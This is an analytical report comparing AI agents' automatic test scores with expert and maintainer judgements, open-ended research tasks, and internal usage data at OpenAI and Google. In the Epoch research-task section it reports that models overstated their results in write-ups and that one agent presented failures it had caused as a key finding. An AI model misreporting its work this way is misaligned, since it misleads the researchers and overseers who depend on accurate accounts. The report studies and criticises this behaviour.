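Measuring an agent's success rate on a sample of new tasks requires someone who can tell which runs succeeded. Open-ended tasks have no single checkable answer, so this usually takes an expert. An expert's low mark could reflect poor work, a harder task or strict grading. METR has twice ruled out task difficulty as the explanation by having both automatic tests and people grade the same work.

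### Code that passes the tests

METR's *Research Update* (2025) used 18 programming tasks from two large open-source projects, a JavaScript library called stdlib and a Python testing tool called Hypothesis. The projects' developers had taken 20 minutes to four hours on each task, with an average of 1.3 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the tasks in a simple scaffold, without seeing the developers' tests. It passed those tests in 38% of runs (95% interval 19% to 57%), excluding runs in which it found the developers' solution online.

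METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's submissions and asked whether the project could accept each one without substantial extra work. They rejected all 15, and each had at least three of the five kinds of fault in the table.

| Fault | 11 submissions that failed the tests | 4 submissions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
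| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Passing the tests was a good sign that the main function worked, but not that the rest of the submission was in order. The percentages are very rough, though, because the last column has only four submissions.

One task was to write a function that extracts part of a text by counting visible characters, so that a family emoji made of several joined symbols counts as one. The agent's version counts the characters by adding one to the number of boundaries between them. It then checks whether the count is zero, which it can never be. No test could detect this check, because it never changes the result, but a careful reviewer would probably ask the agent to remove it.

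The four submissions that passed were close to acceptable. METR's reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix them, about a third of the time the developers had spent on a typical task. An agent can therefore save time even when it doesn't finish the task, although these estimates are rough and leave out the time needed to find the faults.

METR (2026) published a larger comparison in March of that year. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx or pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, reviewed 296 patches for 95 of the benchmark's tasks. Five models wrote the patches, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tasks were much smaller than those in the 2025 study, with human solutions changing about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500.

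METR also had the maintainers review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, without telling them which patches these were. The maintainers accepted only 68%, so some of their decisions must depend on taste, or on standards that have changed since. To allow for this, METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 50%.

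The adjusted scores were 24.2 points lower than the test scores on average, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions.

METR counted every patch that failed the tests as a rejection. To check this, it showed the maintainers 31 such patches, covering 27 tasks, and they found a valid patch for only one task. OpenAI found overly strict tests much more often in its audit, but it audited only tasks that a strong model kept failing.

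The maintainers also rated how close each patch was to being acceptable, and they put about 85% of the human patches at least 80% of the way there. When METR counted every patch that met this 80% threshold as a success, the models' scores were still only about half their test scores. Strictness about final details therefore can't explain most of the gap.

Some of the rejected patches didn't solve the reported problem or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 had fewer patches that failed the tests and more whose only fault was poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in code quality. GPT-5 was substantially worse at code quality than Anthropic's models, which affects its rank when METR converts the results into 50% time horizons.

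| Model | Horizon by the tests | Horizon by the maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second when graded by the tests and joint last when graded by the maintainers. The exact values are unreliable because the tasks cover a narrow range of lengths and METR had to extend the fitted curves beyond the data. But the results suggest that changing the grader can reorder the models as well as lower all their scores.

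It's unclear whether the gap is growing. Adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which could easily be chance. The gap also varied between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, and that person may have been stricter than the other reviewers.

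All five models are now more than a year old, but Claude Fable 5.2's low score on FrontierCode, which applies a similar standard, suggests that the problem persists.

### Tasks that need judgement

A maintainer's review adds requirements to a coding task, but a program can still check the main result, whereas in research even the main result may be a matter of judgement. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested had solved. On a more open-ended research task, Mythos 5 made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

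METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5.1 three tests that differ in how easy the results are to check. In Sunlight, the agent does open-ended research and writes a report. Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA) tests conceptual reasoning. Budget NanoGPT Speedrun is a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, so its result can be measured. Strong performance on the speedrun was one of the main reasons METR (2026) later judged Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks".

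The November update by Kinniment and colleagues at METR added several tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America, summarising a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. One, which may be the LMCA test or a version of it, is to score philosophical arguments, and models did worse at it than people. The other is to design a new evaluation of AI systems, which METR's researchers then score.

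The reported results of the design task seem to conflict. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff didn't consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but also that METR rates newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Both could be true if a design can pass METR's bar without being one METR would use, or if the staff were judging a different set of designs. The models have evidently improved, but there is no sign that METR would delegate this work to them.

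It would help to know how often METR's researchers find a person's design useful. Designing evaluations is hard for people too, as the faults Zhu and colleagues found in popular benchmarks show. If the researchers also rejected most proposals from new colleagues, the absence of useful AI designs would be less striking. The philosophical task is easier to interpret because it includes a human comparison, although scoring an argument is a much narrower job than doing research. Matt Putz, who worked on METR's update, expects trends on such hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

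### Real work and new research

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested six models on work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The rubric for each task lists what Epoch would expect from an employee, and a score of 100% means that Epoch could safely automate the task. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

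The models may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones, so they aren't necessarily two thirds of the way to doing the job. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every result if an employee had submitted it.

Some of the agents' mistakes show a poor understanding of what the work was for. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low token limit for the models it was testing that 22% of their runs couldn't return any answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. In a design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but crammed too much information into its graph. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart.

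Hong published a second round in November, which included the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempts and miss the most important findings.

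The choice of tasks makes it more likely that every model fails. Hong and colleagues had already removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If researchers drop tasks once a model can do them, the results show what agents still can't do, but not what share of Epoch's work they could take over.

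In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI also tested whether two models could invent a new way of training AI. It compared their improvement with that of a recent human-invented method the models hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results can't show how well they invent.

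This is a demanding comparison because it uses a human method that had worked. Most ideas researchers try presumably don't, and a typical human team with the same budget might also have fallen well short. The overstated write-ups are a clearer failure. A researcher who gets a small improvement is still useful if they report it accurately, but exaggerating it creates work for others.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions from unpublished work, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves. The researchers who did the original work judged both results and rejected them. Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, and leading machine-learning conferences reject most human papers too. Still, the pattern resembles Epoch's, in that the agents did competent engineering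 but produced results experts wouldn't accept.

### Explaining the gap

Strict or subjective grading explains some of the gap between test scores and experts' verdicts. The maintainers rejected about a third of the patches that their own projects had once accepted. After METR adjusted for this, the gap was still 24 points, down from 35. Strictness could matter more in the research studies, which have no comparable acceptance rate for people's work.

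Many of the faults in METR's 2025 study involved requirements that the task description didn't state. The description of the emoji function, for instance, doesn't mention documentation. METR made sure the tasks needed no private information, so the agent could have worked out the conventions from the surrounding code. Large projects also have unusually high standards, and a small company might not care about missing documentation.

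METR thinks that better prompts and scaffolds could remove many of these faults. If so, leaving out documentation would be a tendency, as defined in the first section, rather than a lack of ability. Running the same tasks with the project's requirements listed in the prompt would show how much of the gap disappears. This explanation fits Epoch's tasks less well. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples to follow when it made its cluttered graph, and a missing instruction did not cause GPT-6 Astra to mistake a flaw in its experiment for a discovery.

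The lack of quick feedback probably matters more on open-ended tasks. An agent that breaks a program can see a test fail and try again, and reinforcement learning seems to help agents mainly by improving this kind of recovery. But a cluttered graph or an unoriginal research plan produces no error message. Human developers get feedback on such flaws from colleagues. The human patches in METR's comparison had been reviewed before the projects accepted them, while the models had only one attempt.

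An agent could review its own work instead, but only if it can recognise what is wrong with it. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), which had agents carry out whole projects from idea to paper, concludes that its automated reviewer can't be trusted on its own. A review that also checked the projects' underlying materials found three kinds of failure.

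Training may widen the gap, because reinforcement learning works best where a program can score the result. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. METR's faster time-horizon trend also comes mostly from checkable tasks. These findings fit the explanation but don't prove it, because tasks that are easy to check are usually also easier to define, so agents might do better on them even without extra training.

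If the training explanation is right, developers could narrow the gap by using language models to score open-ended work during training. METR raised this possibility in 2025, but it depends on the models scoring the work accurately. If they score a model's work higher than better human work, the training would reward the wrong things.

### Unsolved problems with a checker

Agents' poor results in research contrast with two mathematical results found with models in 2026. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had used Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He released the proof in November. Earlier in the year, a counterexample found with the model Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra.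 Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

No model could have learned these answers in training, because nobody knew them. So the need for an original idea can't be what makes open-ended tasks hard for agents in general. A problem can be open because nobody has solved it, or because nobody has settled what would count as success. These problems were open only because nobody had solved them. The Riemann hypothesis had a precise statement, and the proof was in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Tao pointed out that the Jacobian counterexample is extremely quick to verify.

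A proof checker also helps while the agent is working. In the first section's 20-step example, most runs failed because the agent couldn't undo its errors. If a program rejects each wrong step, the agent can keep trying until it gets that step right, so later steps don't build on an error. The agent won't mistake a faulty proof for a finished one, though it may still pursue an approach that won't lead to a proof.

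Models can still do badly on a task that has a measure of success, as they did on Epoch's training-method task. Each experiment there required training a model, which is slow and expensive compared with checking a line of proof, and a small gain may be due to chance. Mythos 5.2 did well on METR's speedrun, which also has a measurable result, although speeding up training is a narrower goal than inventing a new method. The comparison is loose because both the models and the tasks differ, but it suggests that the speed and reliability of feedback matter as much as whether there is any.

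People also did some of the open-ended part of the mathematics. They chose the problems, and Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann proof until near the end. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's comment that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is much better evidence that a model can solve a hard problem than that it can choose a problem worth solving. Agents often had to make that sort of choice themselves in METR's and Epoch's research tasks.

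Mathematicians, like maintainers, want more than a result that passes the check. The first version of the Riemann proof was 17 million lines long. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Michael Rubinstein (2026) also confirmed a 76,000-line version that followed five days later. Lean accepts both, but a reader trying to understand the proof would prefer the shorter one. In the same month, a committee of physicists and mathematicians accepted OpenAI's proof that a central theory of particle physics is mathematically well defined. However, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues objected that the proof didn't properly credit the human work it builds on, which proof checkers don't test for.

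## How do test results compare with everyday use?

In everyday use, people give an agent whatever comes up in their jobs, whether or not the tasks are easy to score, and step in when it goes wrong. AI companies can record what happens because their own researchers use agents all day, and some published the results in autumn 2026.

### Success without help at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often agents complete researchers' tasks without human help. The figures in the table come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

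| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied with the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run for problems. They succeeded without help at 25% of tasks that involved inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

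Such tasks have no verifier. According to OpenAI's September report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), an AI agent classified each task as a success or a failure, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. The human times were estimates too. OpenAI has since updated its method, so some details may differ for the November figures.

Both choices could make agents look better than they are. Tasks with uncertain outcomes probably include many that need judgement, and agents tend to do badly on those. The classifier may also count some failures as successes. If it did so for one failure in ten, a true success rate of 28% would appear as 35%.

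A task that an agent completes with some help can still be useful to the researcher. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes agents as failing 75% of complex inference coding tasks, but that figure counts any task they finished with help as a failure. In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months involved at least one intervention. If that was still true in October, agents completed more than 70% of tasks of this length, with or without help.

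OpenAI also said in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system could meet that definition and still need help with most long tasks.

### Changes in what people delegate

The unassisted success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, but OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. Such a change could raise the success rate substantially even if the agents didn't improve. Suppose agents' success rates stay at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on inference tasks. If monitoring rises from 10% to 40% of the tasks, the overall success rate rises from 30% to 47%.

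The September report has evidence of changes that could raise or lower the overall rate. Agents' work on monitoring and technical help grew notably between January and August, which would tend to raise the rate if those tasks are easier. But researchers also began to delegate longer and higher-level tasks, which could lower it. Comparing tasks of similar length removes only part of this second effect, because two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

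OpenAI could separate the causes by giving its newest agents a sample of the tasks from March. Without such a test, the best evidence that much of the improvement is real comes from fixed sets of tasks, on which the same companies' models also improved during 2026. Learning which tasks to delegate is useful to the researchers, but it shouldn't count as an improvement in the model.

These researchers are also unusual users because they work at the company that makes the agents and can often ask the people who built them for advice. OpenAI counts anyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure, but even this broad group probably gets more out of agents than most office workers would.

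### A 33-fold gap

Google has published comparable data in its model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes the model and its evaluation. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compares both companies' data with benchmark-based time horizons, using the 80% horizon.

| Source of the 80% horizon | Compared with OpenAI's internal horizon | Compared with Google's internal horizon |
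|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation for matching models | 33 times as long | 41 times as long |
| Extrapolation for the best model on 1 September (26.7 hours) | 133 times | 177 times |
| *AI 2027*, a scenario that forecasts very rapid progress | 111 times | 114 times |

Dividing 26.7 hours by 133 and 177 gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to score them, and that forecasts based on benchmarks badly overstate what agents can do at work. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply.

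The extrapolated horizons are inferred from the relationship between METR's horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index, rather than measured by METR. One objection Naam lists is that this index may not be the right measure. However, METR's own results suggest a similar gap. If GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, and its 80% horizon is a fifth of that, as was typical in 2025, its 80% horizon is 8 hours. This is close to the roughly 6.6 hours implied by the 33-fold ratio and a 12-minute internal horizon. Extrapolation therefore probably isn't the main problem, although METR's estimates for such long tasks are very uncertain.

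The internal horizons need checking too. OpenAI's success rates for the two task-length groups are enough to fit a rough version of METR's curve, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope per doubling of task length | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October value of 16 minutes is close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's ratios. But the October value depends on extending the curve from tasks of several hours, where agents succeed less than half the time, to much shorter ones. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes rather than 16, while the 50% horizon would have changed by only about five minutes.

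The choice of success rate matters even more for the trend, because the same data can support a claim of slow or fast progress. Between March and October, the 80% horizon grew by about 30%, which fits Naam's finding of slow growth. The 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6, doubling about every five months, only somewhat slower than METR's latest trend on benchmarks. Agents improved more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve and limited the growth of the 80% horizon. Changes in delegation could have distorted both trends.

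### Are the horizons measuring the same thing?

Even at 50%, a 40-hour benchmark horizon is 18 times as long as the internal one. Part of this gap may come from different definitions of task length. METR times people who are new to a task, and in its small comparison they took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the company's systems, a two-hour task there could take a newcomer 10 to 36 hours, which could account for much of the gap. An error in METR's human times is a less likely explanation, since the largest systematic error ErnestScribbler considered changed horizons by a factor of only 2.3.

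Results also depend on the kind of task. METR's tasks cover skills needed for research and software engineering, but people at OpenAI may delegate a very different mixture. When METR revised its tasks in January, it noted that the work had highlighted how important it is to define which tasks a horizon describes (METR, 2026). The effect could be large. OpenAI's success rates of 79% and 25% for different types of work correspond to a 39-fold difference in task length on the October curve. This overstates the effect if the monitoring tasks were also shorter, but different kinds of work at one company could plausibly differ by as much as Naam's benchmarks and workplaces do.

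Another objection on Naam's list is that some real tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to get an unworkable idea to work, or to find a bug that isn't there. If a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed at only 80%. Removing those tasks from the October figures would raise the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to about 44. That would narrow a 33-fold gap considerably but not close it.

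The standard of success also differs. A benchmark run only has to pass a verifier, whereas an OpenAI task counts as an unassisted success only if nobody intervened. Researchers may intervene because the agent is slow or because they have changed their minds. People also often get help from colleagues, so a fair comparison between agents and researchers would require data on how often researchers complete such tasks alone.

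The 33-fold ratio compares matching models, so Anthropic being far ahead of the other companies, another possibility on Naam's list, can't explain it. Anthropic hasn't published comparable success rates either. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The 26% can't be compared with OpenAI's 46% because it is a share of all the work, weighted by human working time and based partly on Claude's own ratings.

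Naam is right that a long benchmark horizon is a poor guide to how much work people can hand over without supervision. An agent with an 80% benchmark horizon of several hours may need help with many half-hour jobs. METR's measurements could still be right for METR's tasks, because the differences in human times, task types and definitions of success are together large enough to produce the gap.

### Does success save time?

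An agent that completes a task doesn't necessarily save anyone time. In an early 2025 trial, METR asked 16 experienced open-source developers to work on 246 tasks from their own projects, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. They took 19% longer with AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

The models in that trial are now far out of date. In February 2026, METR reported new data suggesting that more recent models substantially speed developers up. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) also explains why this kind of trial has become unreliable. Some developers refused to take part, or left out tasks they expected AI to speed up, because they might have had to do them without AI. The true speedup was probably larger than the raw data showed. Many developers also now run several agents at once, so the time between starting and finishing a task no longer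 measures how much of their own time it took.

A simple calculation shows how success and time saved can come apart. Suppose it takes someone H hours to do a task alone and c hours to instruct an agent and check its work. The agent succeeds with probability p, and after a failure the person does the whole task. The expected time with the agent is

T = c + (1 − p)H

so using the agent saves time only if c is less than pH.

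| Task | Alone | Instructing and checking | Agent's success rate | Expected time with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small repair | 20 minutes | 20 minutes | 90% | 22 minutes |
| Research task, easy to check | 3 hours | 30 minutes | 46% | 2 hours 7 minutes |
| Research task, hard to check | 3 hours | 90 minutes | 46% | 3 hours 7 minutes |

The agent with a 90% success rate wastes time on the small repair, while the one with a 46% success rate saves almost an hour on the research task that is easy to check. This may partly explain the 2025 slowdown, since experts on a project can often make a change faster than they can explain it and review the result.

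The formula doesn't count any useful work in a failed attempt, or whatever else a person gets done while the agent runs. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October, and that more than two thirds of researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents running at once. An agent that needs only a few minutes of attention can be worth using even if its success rate is fairly low.

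A success rate also leaves out the time people spend reading poor work and correcting mistakes that nobody noticed at first. On 6 October, OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Researchers interviewed at OpenAI complained about "AI slop" and criticised agents' research judgement.

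OpenAI's researchers evidently still find agents valuable. The median researcher used $2,400 of agent computing per day in October at list prices, 62% more than in September, according to EconoTimes. Some of that increase may reflect more expensive models. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. But the question was hypothetical, and the developers in METR's trial were wrong about whether AI had saved them time.

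According to Google figures reported in Newsroom America's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026), software engineers who used the model in the company's coding tool increased their agentic code submissions by more than 35%, while rollbacks fell by nearly a third. A rollback undoes a change after a project has accepted it, so it can reveal faults that the original tests missed. More submissions don't necessarily mean more useful work, because engineers could divide the same work into smaller changes.

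The Chrome browser team says it used the model to separate the code for handling web pages from an old folder of about 6 million lines, and finished months of work in weeks. The agent didn't need a time horizon of several months, because engineers could divide the project into parts and correct mistakes along the way.

Faster work on individual tasks may not speed up a whole research programme. If agents did 30% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, a ten-week project would still take seven weeks. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although agents are automating some parts of it.

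By contrast, METR's November assessment of Anthropic found that the company's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. However, this wasn't a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR considered most informative. The two companies may really differ, but they were also measured differently. Models could improve faster on well-defined tasks without research as a whole speeding up by the same amount.
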